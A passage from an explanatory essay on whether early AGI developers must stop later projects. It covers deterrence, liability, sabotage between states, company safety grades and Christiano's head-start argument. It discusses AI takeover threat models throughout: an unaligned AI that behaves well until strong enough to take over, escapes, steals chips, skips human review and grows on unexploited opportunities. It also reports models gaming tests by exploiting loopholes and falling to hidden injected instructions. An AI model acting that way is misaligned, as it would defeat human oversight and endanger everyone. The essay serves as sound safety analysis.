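| 20% | loss of $10 billion | no | zero |
| 5% | gain of $5 billion | yes | loss of $450 billion |
| 0.1% | gain of $9.9 billion | yes | gain of $40 billion |

Alignment work that cuts the risk from 20% to 5% makes society worse off here, because the developer then goes ahead. Stafford and colleagues find the same effect in their model of a race, where safety research can increase the total risk by making a more dangerous version worth deploying. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements only reduce the risk. That level is lower when the competitors are more hostile, because hostile competitors are more willing to deploy in the first place.

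Zuckerberg also argues that companies have a strong reason to prevent their models from causing harm, because they face "significant liability" if it happens. Liability does narrow the valley, but a company can't pay more than it owns, which in this example is 1% of the damage. If the catastrophe killed everyone, no court would be left to award damages. The developer's main deterrent would then be fear for their own life, which doesn't account for what everyone else would lose.

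The valley also gets wider as AGI gets cheaper, because poorer builders can then afford it and they have less to lose. A start-up worth $1 billion that hoped to gain $500 million would deploy at any risk below 50%. It could be as rational and as selfish as the larger company and still accept five times the risk.

Guest and colleagues recommend licences, so that somebody with society's interests in mind can refuse a deployment, and limits on how many actors can decide alone to deploy. They don't conclude that people should stop working on alignment.

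### How far do developers differ?

Developers already differ widely in what they do about these risks. For the Future of Life Institute's index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table shows the overall grades from the latest two editions, along with the newer edition's grades in two of its six categories. The safety framework category covers a company's policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The existential safety category covers its plans for keeping control of very advanced AI.

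| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety framework, 2026 | Existential safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F | F |

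Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published no safety framework. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and wrote that Mistral's leaders consistently downplayed the risks of frontier AI. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) had already reported in December that the top performers were pulling further ahead of the rest.

The grades partly measure how much a company discloses. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which took the last four places, did not answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). In response to its result, Mistral said the index doesn't suit how it develops models. A company could be more careful than its public documents suggest, but outsiders would have no way to know.

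Results from direct tests of the models are less consistent. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the start-up Gray Swan measured how often models exploit loopholes to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. But another Google model was the most resistant to malicious instructions hidden in a text. Attackers compromised it 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. Lack of money can't explain that result, because Nvidia is one of the richest companies in the world.

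The heads of these companies also disagree in public about whether to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He promised to give independent evaluators the same access as Anthropic employees, and called for coordination first among companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman agreed and said OpenAI would admit such evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but added that research itself was unlikely to slow.

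Zuckerberg disagreed. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that he said it was up to each company to make its own technology safe, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months without asking anyone else to wait. The delay is some evidence for his view that a company can restrain itself, but it is weaker evidence about AGI, where the delay might have to be longer and the reward for going first would be much larger.

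These statements are a poor guide to what the companies do. Musk supported Amodei, yet his company xAI failed the safety index, while Meta came fourth. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain dangers, and some cited what competitors might do. If even the most cautious companies make their restraint depend on what others do, a careless company behind them can change how they behave.

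### What if alignment methods spread too?

The case for stopping later projects is weakest if those projects are about as safe as the first. Followers read the leaders' papers, hire their staff and build on their models, so they can learn methods for making AI safe as well as methods for making it powerful. A follower that copies a complete training recipe may copy the safety measures too, even if its managers don't care about them. If it builds on a well-aligned open model, it may get them without any effort.

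Safe practices can also spread because they help a company compete. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. The idea of outside evaluation recently spread fast. Altman matched Amodei's offer on it within days, and by early December a White House body had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). However, an auditor may see much less than an evaluator with an employee's access.

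If every follower adopted a sound method, most of the reason for a pivotal act would disappear. But followers tend to copy the parts that help them sell a product. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to be helpful before training it to refuse harmful requests. A tester of the early version, which OpenAI never intended to release, posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress and received suggestions for assassinating named leading figures in the field. A follower who copied only the helpfulness training would have had a working product and could have stopped there.

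Copying also does little against criminals, who would strip the safeguards out of any model whose weights they held.

Other failures don't require bad intent. A method that works on today's models may not work on more capable ones, and success with the weaker models can make people overconfident. Guest and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose strange behavior in 2023 drew wide attention to alignment. Microsoft could probably have prevented this with existing techniques, but Guest and colleagues think it may have been better for the world that it didn't, because a well-behaved chatbot might have suggested that the problem was solved. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a commentary on Amodei's argument, similarly objects that if even the best current practice is woefully inadequate, it helps little when everyone else catches up with it.

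Copying also spreads mistakes. If the leaders' method has a flaw that shows up only at high levels of capability, agreement among developers will look like confirmation that the method works, but every system that relies on it may fail at about the same point. The leaders would then have no aligned AI with which to stop unsafe projects.

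## Can deterrence prevent both deliberate and accidental catastrophe?

Deterrence discourages an action by making people expect to suffer for it. If threats kept every owner of an AGI from attacking and every careless builder from switching one on, premise 4 of the proliferation argument would be false. Threats are more likely to stop an attacker, who intends the disaster, than a careless builder, who doesn't expect one.

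### When a threat works

A threat deters someone if four conditions hold:

- They know what is forbidden.
- They expect others to identify and punish them.
- They fear the penalty more than they value the gain.
- They control whether the forbidden event happens.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) draws a longer list of requirements from the study of military deterrence. It also requires that nobody can reach the unwanted result without crossing the forbidden line, and that whoever makes the threat is able and willing to carry it out.

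The four conditions can be written as an inequality. An actor holds back if

e × c × L > G

Here e is the chance that the act leads to the event that others punish, c is the chance that somebody then identifies and punishes the actor, L is the size of the penalty, and G is what the actor gains compared with their best alternative. All four are the actor's own estimates, so a penalty the actor doesn't believe in doesn't deter them.

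Suppose the owner of an AGI considers ordering it to wreck a rival's power grid. The owner intends the damage, so e is 1. The attack would gain the owner $20 billion, and retaliation would cost the owner $100 billion. If the chance of retaliation is 60%, the expected penalty is $60 billion, so the owner holds back. The threat works as long as the owner puts the chance of retaliation above 20%. It fails against someone who expects to win outright, as in Herd's many-player dilemma, or who doesn't mind dying.

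A builder might stand to gain $5 billion from launching an AGI, but face a penalty of everything it owns, $100 billion, if it lost control of the system. If the true chance of losing control is 10%, the expected penalty is $10 billion, and a builder who knew this would hold back. But if the builder thinks the chance is 0.1%, it expects a penalty of only $100 million and goes ahead. To deter it, the penalty would have to be $5 trillion, fifty times what it owns. If the system kills everyone, c is zero and no penalty is large enough.

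The alternative is to punish the risky conduct, such as training a powerful system without agreed safety tests, whether or not a disaster follows. The builder knows whether it has done the tests, so e is 1 again. With a 30% chance of detection, the expected loss from a $20 billion fine is $6 billion, which exceeds the gain, so the builder holds back even though it still thinks the risk is 0.1%.

A much smaller chance of detection is enough if the builder has a safe and legal alternative. If it could do the tests and launch four months later, skipping them gains only the value of those four months. If that value is $1 billion, the same fine works whenever the chance of detection is above 5%. But inspectors have to be able to detect the conduct before the disaster, which is difficult.

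### Damages for near misses

Ordinary liability penalizes harm, so it does little to deter a builder who expects to cause none. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, law professor Gabriel Weil adds that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate. He proposes making developers pay for that risk after a smaller accident, while the courts still function.

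Under current US law, victims generally have to show that a developer failed to take reasonable care, and refraining from building the system doesn't count as a reasonable precaution. Weil's first step is to apply strict liability instead, which requires no proof of negligence. Courts already use it for unusually dangerous activities. *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger.

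The second step is to add punitive damages, which go beyond the victims' losses. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* explains that developers should expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. Suppose a system has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $10 trillion, and a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident for a related reason. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $10 billion. To make the developer face that cost in advance, a court would have to add $100 billion to the damages for the smaller accident. If the smaller accident had only a 1% chance of happening, the court would have to add $1 trillion, and the developer would go bankrupt long before paying it.

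In the discussion of his summary *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil concedes that the scheme would not work very well if decision-makers expect near misses to be rare. An AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to take over would produce no near miss. He also acknowledges that companies might learn to prevent small accidents without doing much to prevent a large one. He would therefore award punitive damages only where the cheapest way to prevent the small accident also reduces the risk of the large one.

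Near misses alone don't solve the problem of the overconfident builder, who probably thinks a small accident is unlikely too. Weil proposes compulsory insurance that grows with the system's dangerous capabilities. If an insurer puts the chance of a $100 billion claim at 10%, it will charge at least $10 billion, which the builder has to pay before training starts. The premium therefore depends on the insurer's estimate of the risk, not the builder's. However, an insurer has no reason to charge for human extinction, since nobody would be left to file a claim. It would take that risk into account only if smaller accidents could lead to punitive damages.

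Legislators would probably have to create much of this scheme. Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and there is no precedent for basing them on harm that might have happened but didn't. Weil still argues, in a commentary for LawAI, that small changes in legal doctrine could make liability work for very large harms. But it would work only for companies with assets in a country whose courts enforce the rules. A criminal group would not buy insurance, and a start-up with little to lose might risk training without it.

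### Penalties for unlicensed training

A law could make it a crime to train a system above a certain size without a licence. The state would then punish the conduct directly, and it could send managers to prison if their company couldn't pay the fine.

The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a digest by the US Justice Department's research agency, reports that for ordinary crime, the chance of being caught deters far more than the severity of the punishment. If the same holds for AGI projects, a 50% chance of a $10 billion fine would probably deter more people than a 5% chance of a $100 billion fine, though the expected cost is the same. But a company that employs lawyers to calculate such risks may respond to expected cost more than a burglar does.

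Suppose inspectors find nine in ten large unlicensed projects but only one in fifty small ones. To deter a small group that hopes to gain $5 million, the penalty would have to be equivalent to losing more than $250 million. The group could never pay such a fine, and the low chance of detection would also weaken the threat of prison. As training gets cheaper, more of the dangerous projects will be small. Penalties for unlicensed training are therefore most useful in the early years, when the builders are large companies. How long they remain that useful depends on whether inspectors can detect smaller training runs.

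A penalty can also backfire once a builder has broken the rule, because the builder may hurry to finish if success could put it out of the law's reach. A commenter on Weil's summary argued that a company able to kill millions of people would become a global power and might care much less about national laws. At that stage the authorities would have to stop the project by force.

Licensing also has no effect on governments that run or shelter AGI projects, because a domestic regulator cannot fine a foreign state.

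### Sabotage between states

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will threaten each other's AI projects directly. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state that saw a rival bidding for AI dominance would interfere with the rival's training runs. If that failed, it might attack the rival's data centres with cyberweapons or even missiles.

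The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, while sabotage happens before the AI is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this sabotage to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They add that the threat doesn't depend on the victim knowing who was responsible.

This makes sabotage better suited than liability to preventing accidents. The clearest trigger that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research on their own and design their successors. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to be the most likely path to dominance and also a likely way to lose control. A government's confidence that it could control the process would not protect its project from a rival who disagreed.

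The threat of sabotage may still be too weak to deter a state. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Suppose a project costs $10 billion and success would be worth $1 trillion to the state. If failure costs only the money spent, trying is worthwhile on average unless sabotage has more than a 99% chance of succeeding.

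MIRI doubts that sabotage could come close to that. Engineers can restore a corrupted training run from the last sound version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have. MIRI accepts that much worse odds than these might deter a risk-averse government, but fear of a rival succeeding first could make that government less cautious. Threatening to attack other targets as well would raise the penalty, but also the risk of war.

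Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race. Such a state must spend money protecting its project, and it may choose safer methods if rivals reserve their harshest responses for the riskiest ones. This defends sabotage only as a way to slow a race, and the proliferation argument's critics need more than that. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, estimates a chance of about 25% that deterrence delays AI by at least six months. He multiplies a 70% chance that China expects to lose its power if the US builds superintelligence alone, a 60% chance that China then acts forcefully enough, and a 60% chance that the US backs down.

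Even a credible threat might not deter a careless developer, who may not realise they are close to the forbidden line. MIRI points out that AI's share in AI research grows gradually, so there may be no clear moment when a recursion begins. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague lines can deter too. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. But people who plan a cyberattack know they are doing something hostile and can keep well away from a vague line, whereas a laboratory that regards its work as ordinary product development has no such warning.

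Small projects are a bigger problem for deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on AI development needing billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. But if costs fall at the rate assumed earlier, a training run that costs $1 billion would cost about $57 million two years later. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that better algorithms can make chips and data centres a poor guide to a rival's progress. His example is DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025. If intelligence agencies can miss a well-known company's progress, they are likely to miss a small group's. But a strong state that did find such a group in a weak country could sabotage it with little fear of retaliation.

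When projects are hidden, mistaking a harmless one for a threat and missing a dangerous one are both serious risks. Arnold describes how the US might attack a harmless Chinese cloud-computing programme because it had seen a stockpile of chips, or overlook a new model design that gave China the lead. States that fear sabotage also have strong reasons to hide and protect their work. If they do this well enough, the milder options in *Superintelligence Strategy* are no longer available, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that only the threat of missiles would remain. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the US nor China could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

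Mutual sabotage could also make proliferation worse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that laboratories would need enough security to keep their AI from non-state groups, but not so much that rival states could no longer see and sabotage it. Delaney lists avoiding the highest level of cybersecurity as a policy that supporters of MAIM could recommend. But security weak enough for a foreign intelligence service to get through might also let others steal the AI, which would increase the number of owners to deter.

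MIRI would prohibit activities at an earlier stage, such as making advanced chips or gathering many of them in one place. These are easier to see than a change in how a laboratory does its research, and a state would have more time to stop them. But the prohibition would also delay useful AI.

### What deterrence adds to other measures

BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety courses, treats deterrence as one of several ways to make a world with many potential AI developers safer. Nonproliferation reduces the number of actors who can take a catastrophic risk, deterrence makes taking it less attractive, and assurance lets developers show one another that they are holding back. BlueDot also suggests informing developers about the risks, sharing the benefits of AI and speeding up safety research. Each of these can make a threat more effective by changing a term in the inequality.

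| Measure | Effect on a builder's decision |
|---|---|
| Nonproliferation | Inspectors have fewer projects to watch, so c rises |
| Assurance | Builders have less reason to hurry, so G falls |
| Information about risks | Overconfident builders raise their estimate of e |
| Shared benefits | Losing the race costs less, so G falls |
| Faster safety research | A safe alternative becomes available, so G falls |

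BlueDot sees deterrence mainly as a remedy for externalities, where a builder takes the profit and others bear most of the risk. It recommends informing builders who misjudge the danger. The earlier example supports this distinction. If that builder came to believe the risk was 6% instead of 0.1%, the expected penalty would rise from $100 million to $6 billion and the builder would hold back, without any change in the law.

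Threats and assurances can also conflict. Mazarr wants the US and China to formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, because he fears that constant readiness to attack would lead to war through a misunderstanding. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, think states will accept inspections only if someone can punish violations. The better policy for preventing accidents is the one that leaves more projects open to inspection, and threats of sabotage give their targets a strong reason to hide.

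BlueDot mentions in a footnote that deterring proliferation can serve nonproliferation. This may be the most useful way to apply deterrence to the problem of small builders. Few companies make advanced chips, rent out large amounts of computing power or train models worth copying. These companies are rich, easy to find and able to control what they sell or publish, so they are far easier to deter than their customers. A heavy penalty for releasing a dangerous model's weights could keep those weights from thousands of people who could not be deterred directly.

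## Would a head start let early aligned systems contain later unaligned ones?

Even an owner undeterred by any threat may fail if aligned systems already control far more of the world's resources. Anyone who accepts premise 4 has to deny this. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who replied to Yudkowsky in 2022, thinks early aligned systems could reduce the danger so much that nobody would need a pivotal act.

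In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano accepts that powerful AI has a good chance of permanently taking control from humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. But he claims that aligned AI can shorten the dangerous period by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly, and using up the "free energy" on which an unaligned AI would otherwise grow. He states this disagreement, like most of his others, without arguing for it.

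### Small reductions that add up

The five projects in the earlier example, each with an annual risk of 2%, together had a 64% chance of causing a catastrophe within ten years. If AI helps researchers find a reliable alignment method after three years, and every project then adopts it, the total risk falls to 26%. If a convincing demonstration also persuades two of the five projects to stop at the start, it falls to 17%. If a shortage of free energy then halves the remaining projects' annual risk, it falls to 9%. The three changes together remove most of the risk, though no single one is decisive.

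It is uncertain how much alignment research would gain. Christiano expects that by the time AI doubles the pace of AI research, it will also greatly speed up alignment work. When somebody objected in a forum discussion that it would speed up dangerous work too, Christiano answered that AI only needs to speed up beneficial work as much as dangerous work. But if both go twice as fast, alignment research finishes first only if it would have done so anyway. The gain also depends on whether people can check what the AI proposes. Yudkowsky doubts that they can, while Christiano points out that in almost every field, checking a solution is much easier than finding one.

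Christiano himself says demonstrations may not achieve much. He expects no strong consensus about the danger until AI already poses a meaningful risk of catastrophe each year, and COVID made him less confident that humanity would respond well.

### What an unaligned AI would grow on

In physics, free energy is energy that can still do work, such as the charge in a battery. Christiano uses the term for opportunities that a new AI could exploit to grow very quickly. He gives no examples, but at least four kinds of opportunity fit the description.

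Fixing software flaws is one area where a head start could help. Suppose a program has 1,000 unknown flaws, and two AIs each have a 95% chance of finding any particular one. If the unaligned AI searches first, it finds about 950. If the aligned AI searches first and engineers fix what it finds, about 50 flaws are left, and the unaligned AI finds 47 or 48 of them. It would find even fewer if the two AIs tended to overlook the same flaws.

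Early aligned AIs could also help contain later unaligned ones by using up idle compute. An escaped AI needs chips to run copies of itself, and it could use spare capacity in a data centre for some time without anyone noticing. If aligned AIs already keep those chips busy with valuable work, the escaped AI has to pay for them or displace users who will complain.

Unexploited profits work in a similar way. The first AI that predicts share prices better than anyone else can multiply its money quickly. Once many AIs trade on the same information, prices already reflect it and a newcomer earns only an ordinary return.

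The last is unclaimed influence. An unusually persuasive AI could win the trust of officials and investors who have no comparable adviser. If they already have good AI advisers, the new AI has to win them over despite those advisers' warnings.

Even once aligned AIs exist, someone has to do the work of removing free energy, meaning the unexploited opportunities that a later unaligned system could use. Often nobody profits from that work, as when a small hospital runs old software that no company wants to maintain. Anthropic's Mythos model could find unknown software flaws so cheaply that many probably remained, although defenders can pay for the same search.

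A shortage of free energy would also make it harder for a leader to carry out a pivotal act. If slightly weaker systems have already secured the networks and taken the available chips, the leader can't easily overpower everybody else. Christiano's reply therefore challenges premise 5 as well as premise 4.

This argument assumes that the early systems are aligned. In an interview with Filan, host of the AI podcast AXRP, Christiano describes a failure in which every human has the equivalent of ten bad employees. There might be 10 billion people and 100 billion AIs of roughly human ability, and by default the AIs would also run most of the important militaries. If those AIs had different goals for the future than people do, the unaligned systems would have the head start, and people would have nobody else to delegate the work to and no power to reverse the change.

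### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano had already given a more general reason to expect a head start to last in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He assumes that people with aligned AIs could use any strategy that an unaligned AI could use to gain influence, so if they start with 99% of the world's resources, they should end up with about 99% of the influence over the long-term future.

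The name comes from a proof in game theory. In noughts and crosses, the player who moves second can't have a strategy that guarantees a win. If such a strategy existed, the first player could put a mark anywhere, pretend to have moved second and follow the same strategy, because an extra mark never does harm. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible.

Christiano's setting has many players who act at the same time, so this proof doesn't apply directly, but similar reasoning works in a simple case. Suppose 100 equally strong players compete for a fixed prize under rules that treat them all alike. One is hostile and the other 99 are allies. If the allies all adopt the hostile player's strategy, everyone is in the same position and gets 1% of the prize on average, so the allies together get 99% on average.

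If the winner takes everything, an average share of 99% means a 1% chance of losing it all. Proliferation makes this worse, because the allies would have a 50% chance of losing at least one of 69 such contests with successive newcomers. The calculation also assumes that the players can't destroy the prize by fighting over it.

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. One is that an aligned AI may act cautiously and wait for people to approve its plans, a handicap known as the alignment tax. A critic of the post added that an AI that respects its users' wishes will also defer to their mistakes, so it may be unable to copy a subtle strategy. Christiano answered that users can ask for something broad, such as money and influence that remain under their control, and let the AI work out how to get them.

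People are also easier to harm than machines. A pandemic, a famine or a loss of breathable air would hurt the people who direct the aligned AIs, but those AIs couldn't use the same attacks against an opponent that doesn't eat or breathe.

People also have difficulty acting together. They disagree, obey laws and customs, and often don't know exactly what they want, while an unaligned AI could pursue one clear goal without having to persuade anyone.

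Many people also care less about the distant future than an unaligned AI might. Christiano thinks this would reduce their lead only once. If people devote half of their resources to the long term and the AI devotes all of its own, a lead of 1,000 to 1 becomes 500 to 1. In the discussion below the post, he added another exception, that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

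Some readers concluded that the assumption has so many exceptions that it is more or less false. Christiano treats it as a goal. If researchers can make it approximately true, the share of resources that aligned systems control will largely determine the outcome.

Timing is also a problem, because copying an opponent's strategy in a duel is useless after they have fired. Defenders of the assumption reply that it only requires an equally good strategy to exist, so nobody has to wait and copy. But the larger side's best strategy might be to destroy the unaligned AI before it attacks, which requires knowing where the AI is.

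### A lead of a thousand to one

A simple growth model makes the head start easier to assess. An incumbent group of aligned systems has 1,000 units of resources, such as chips and money, and an unaligned entrant has 1. If both grow by 10% a month, the incumbents stay 1,000 times larger for ever. If the entrant grows faster, it catches up after t months, where

t = log(1,000) ÷ log((1 + entrant's growth) ÷ (1 + incumbents' growth))

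If the entrant grows 30% a month and the incumbents grow 10%, this is log(1,000) ÷ log(1.3 ÷ 1.1), or about 41 months. The table also shows when the entrant would reach smaller fractions of the incumbents' resources.

| Entrant's growth per month | Months to reach 1% | Months to reach 10% | Months to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | never | never | never |
| 15% | 52 | 104 | 155 |
| 20% | 26 | 53 | 79 |
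| 30% | 14 | 28 | 41 |
| 50% | 7 | 15 | 22 |
| 100% | 4 | 8 | 12 |

A large lead gives less protection than it seems to. A lead of 1,000 to 1 lasts only three times as long as a lead of 10 to 1 at the same growth rates. But the incumbents can act before the entrant catches up. An entrant that grows 30% a month takes 14 months to reach 1% of their size, and if they notice it then, they still have more than two years to shut it down.

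Using up free energy would slow the entrant. Suppose it finds enough easy opportunities to grow 30% a month for a year, then can grow only as fast as everybody else. Its resources would stay at about 0.7% of the incumbents'. That is enough for Christiano's reply to hold, provided 0.7% is too little to destroy everybody else.

### What could make the entrant faster?

An unaligned AI wouldn't have to wait for human approval. Suppose the incumbents' AIs grow in rounds of investment, each taking three days of AI work and four days of human review. An equally capable entrant that skips the review completes a round every three days instead of every seven. If the incumbents grow 10% a month, the entrant grows 25% and draws level after about four and a half years. Incumbents could reduce this disadvantage by letting trusted AIs do most of the review, but the review's safety would then depend on those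 AIs being aligned.

The entrant could also ignore the law. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* treats this as a basic asymmetry, since defensive AI has to stay within legal limits and hostile AI doesn't. An entrant can steal chips and money that an incumbent would have to obtain legally. But a company can borrow money, sign contracts openly and call the police, while a fugitive AI has to hide its purchases and risks losing everything if investigators find it. Breaking the law helps most when the entrant needs to grow only briefly before it attacks.

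An entrant with no concern for bystanders could also run dangerous experiments without protecting people nearby, or threaten a city to get what it wants. The incumbents' AIs would refuse to do either if they were aligned with decent owners. This difference matters more in conflict than in ordinary business, where harming bystanders doesn't usually do much to increase the output of goods such as chips.

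These advantages might make the entrant's monthly growth rate two or three times the incumbents'. Even then, a lead of 1,000 to 1 would last for years. But the head start looks much weaker if the entrant doesn't need to catch up.

### Why equal power might not be enough

A supporter of MIRI's position put this objection to Christiano in a published discussion of Yudkowsky's views. Suppose that, five years after the invention of AGI, developers could build aligned systems as powerful as the strongest unaligned ones. The supporter argued that people would still have to carry out a pivotal act immediately or die. Equal capability doesn't protect anyone if attackers have the advantage, because defenders have to block every way of killing humanity and an attacker needs only one that works.

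*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* makes a similar point about growth. An AI that wins in any one field sufficient for a takeover can break the defences in all the others. The post recommends several layers of defence, so that one may stop what another lets through. It concludes that the balance between offence and defence is uncertain, and that a world with many AIs could face extinction even if researchers had solved alignment.

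In the growth model, the important threshold is therefore the share of resources an attacker needs for a fatal strike. One forum commenter guessed that, with current technology, a hostile group with 0.25% of the world's resources would probably win. An entrant that starts at 0.1% and grows 30% a month would reach that share in five to six months, when the incumbents would still be about 400 times larger. If 0.1% were enough, the entrant wouldn't need to grow, and the head start wouldn't protect against a surprise attack.

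Christiano disagreed with the objection. He noted that terrorists also want to find a way to kill enormous numbers of people, and that their failure so far isn't luck. He expects attacks to become easier gradually, which would give people time to develop protective technology, restrict particular dangerous materials and eventually agree on stronger international controls. He accepts that this may one day require something like a world government, but he doubts that a single act by an AI laboratory would create one.

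He also thinks calendar time is the wrong measure. If aligned AIs do a century's worth of thinking in a year, they may have a century's worth of preparation for the next year's dangers. This helps only if the preparation is mostly thinking, and some preparation, such as building a vaccine factory, still takes time. An attacker's AIs can also think quickly.

Christiano adds that if developers could build aligned AI as capable as any other AI, people who deliberately cause trouble would pose more of the remaining danger than misaligned AI. Herd's ruthless owner is one such person. Alignment research does little to stop such an owner, but well-prepared incumbents might still contain them.

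### What would settle the disagreement?

The speed of AI progress matters most. Christiano told Filan that he expects one to five years between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete. He thinks Yudkowsky would see a good chance that the gap is only about a month. Christiano bases his estimate on the cost of AI, which he thinks halves roughly every year. Once AIs can replace workers, each halving effectively doubles the workforce, although bottlenecks limit the gain. If the price instead falls 4.2-fold a year, as assumed earlier, it halves about every six months, which points towards the shorter end of Christiano's range.

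*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* traces many of their disagreements to this difference. A pivotal act makes more sense if AI advances in sudden jumps, because weaker systems then have little time to prepare the world. The reviewer would still replace the term "pivotal act" with "AI defense system", which allows for more forms of protection.

A sudden jump in capability would also undermine the idea of using up free energy, since early systems can only use up the opportunities they can find. A much more capable entrant may find software flaws, weapons or ways to make money that earlier AIs missed.

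MIRI cites the board game Go as evidence that such jumps happen. Within a year, AI went from never having beaten a human professional in a match to never losing one to the best. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, took three days to go from knowing nothing about the game to playing far better than any human. But learning Go requires little more than compute, while gaining control of the physical world also takes materials, factories and time. Christiano doubts that an AI could conceal a large jump in ability until it was ready to strike, because developers constantly train their systems to do impressive things, and training selects against those that hold back.

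Four companies released closely matched models in early 2026, which fits Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's. But benchmarks for ordinary tasks may not measure the ability that matters most in a conflict.

Several of the disputed facts are measurable before anyone builds a dangerous AGI:

| Question | Evidence for relying on a head start | Evidence for acting early |
|---|---|---|
| Do new AIs find fresh opportunities? | They find few flaws in software that older AIs have already checked | They find as many as before |
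| How costly is human oversight? | Supervised AIs work almost as fast as unsupervised ones | Reviews take up most of the time |
| Can defenders find a small hostile project? | Test teams get caught within weeks | Test teams stay hidden for months |
| How much does an attacker need? | Small teams fail in repeated exercises | One small team can disable a much larger defender |

The software test would be the easiest to run. After one generation of models has searched a program for flaws and engineers have fixed them, researchers could have the next generation search it again. If each generation finds fewer serious flaws than the last, at least this supply of free energy is running out. Researchers would learn less from exercises in computer networks about how much an attacker needs for a fatal strike in other domains, because a biological attack, for example, depends on different materials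 and defences.

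## Can defences be ready before dangerous systems spread?

If people could withstand anything a later AGI project might do, nobody would need to stop it. Eli Tyre, who writes on LessWrong, argues that they could not if at least one form of attack favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and an AI could develop it with few resources or without being noticed. In that case, he argues, somebody has to act before anyone switches on a hostile AI.

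A form of attack favours the attacker if defending against it takes more resources than carrying it out. To explain what it means to favour intelligence, Tyre imagines two AIs that score 100 and 150 on some scale of intelligence and fight each other with fleets of drones. Tyre asks how many more drones the less intelligent AI needs to win. If a few more are enough, material resources decide the outcome, and aligned systems that start with most of the world's resources are fairly safe. If it needs hundreds of times as many, the aligned systems' head start gives them little protection.

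Cost matters because governments can ban a weapon that is expensive and conspicuous. This is how they have limited the spread of nuclear weapons, which strongly favour the attacker. To do the same with an AGI's weapons, they would have to foresee each one and ban it in advance. If a weapon is both cheap and hard to defend against, Tyre sees no remedy except pre-emption.

If no such weapon exists, he thinks a large number of fairly well-aligned AIs could hold off even the most powerful system in the world. That assumes the most powerful system is not far ahead of the next best and that the AIs do not collude.

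### The attacker picks the weakest front

Tyre expects both conditions to hold because of adverse selection. An attacker can choose its form of attack, so the defenders' safety depends largely on their weakest defence. If there are ten possible forms of attack and the defenders have a 95% chance of being secure against each, they have only a 60% chance of being secure against all ten. Raising that to 95% would require a 99.5% chance for each.

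He also records two doubts about this argument. A reader objected that weapons which strongly favour the attacker are rare in history. Russia, for example, could choose among many ways to attack Ukraine and still failed to overwhelm it. The second doubt is that an advantage on one front seldom wins a war. German submarines came close to cutting off Allied shipping in the First World War, but Germany lost.

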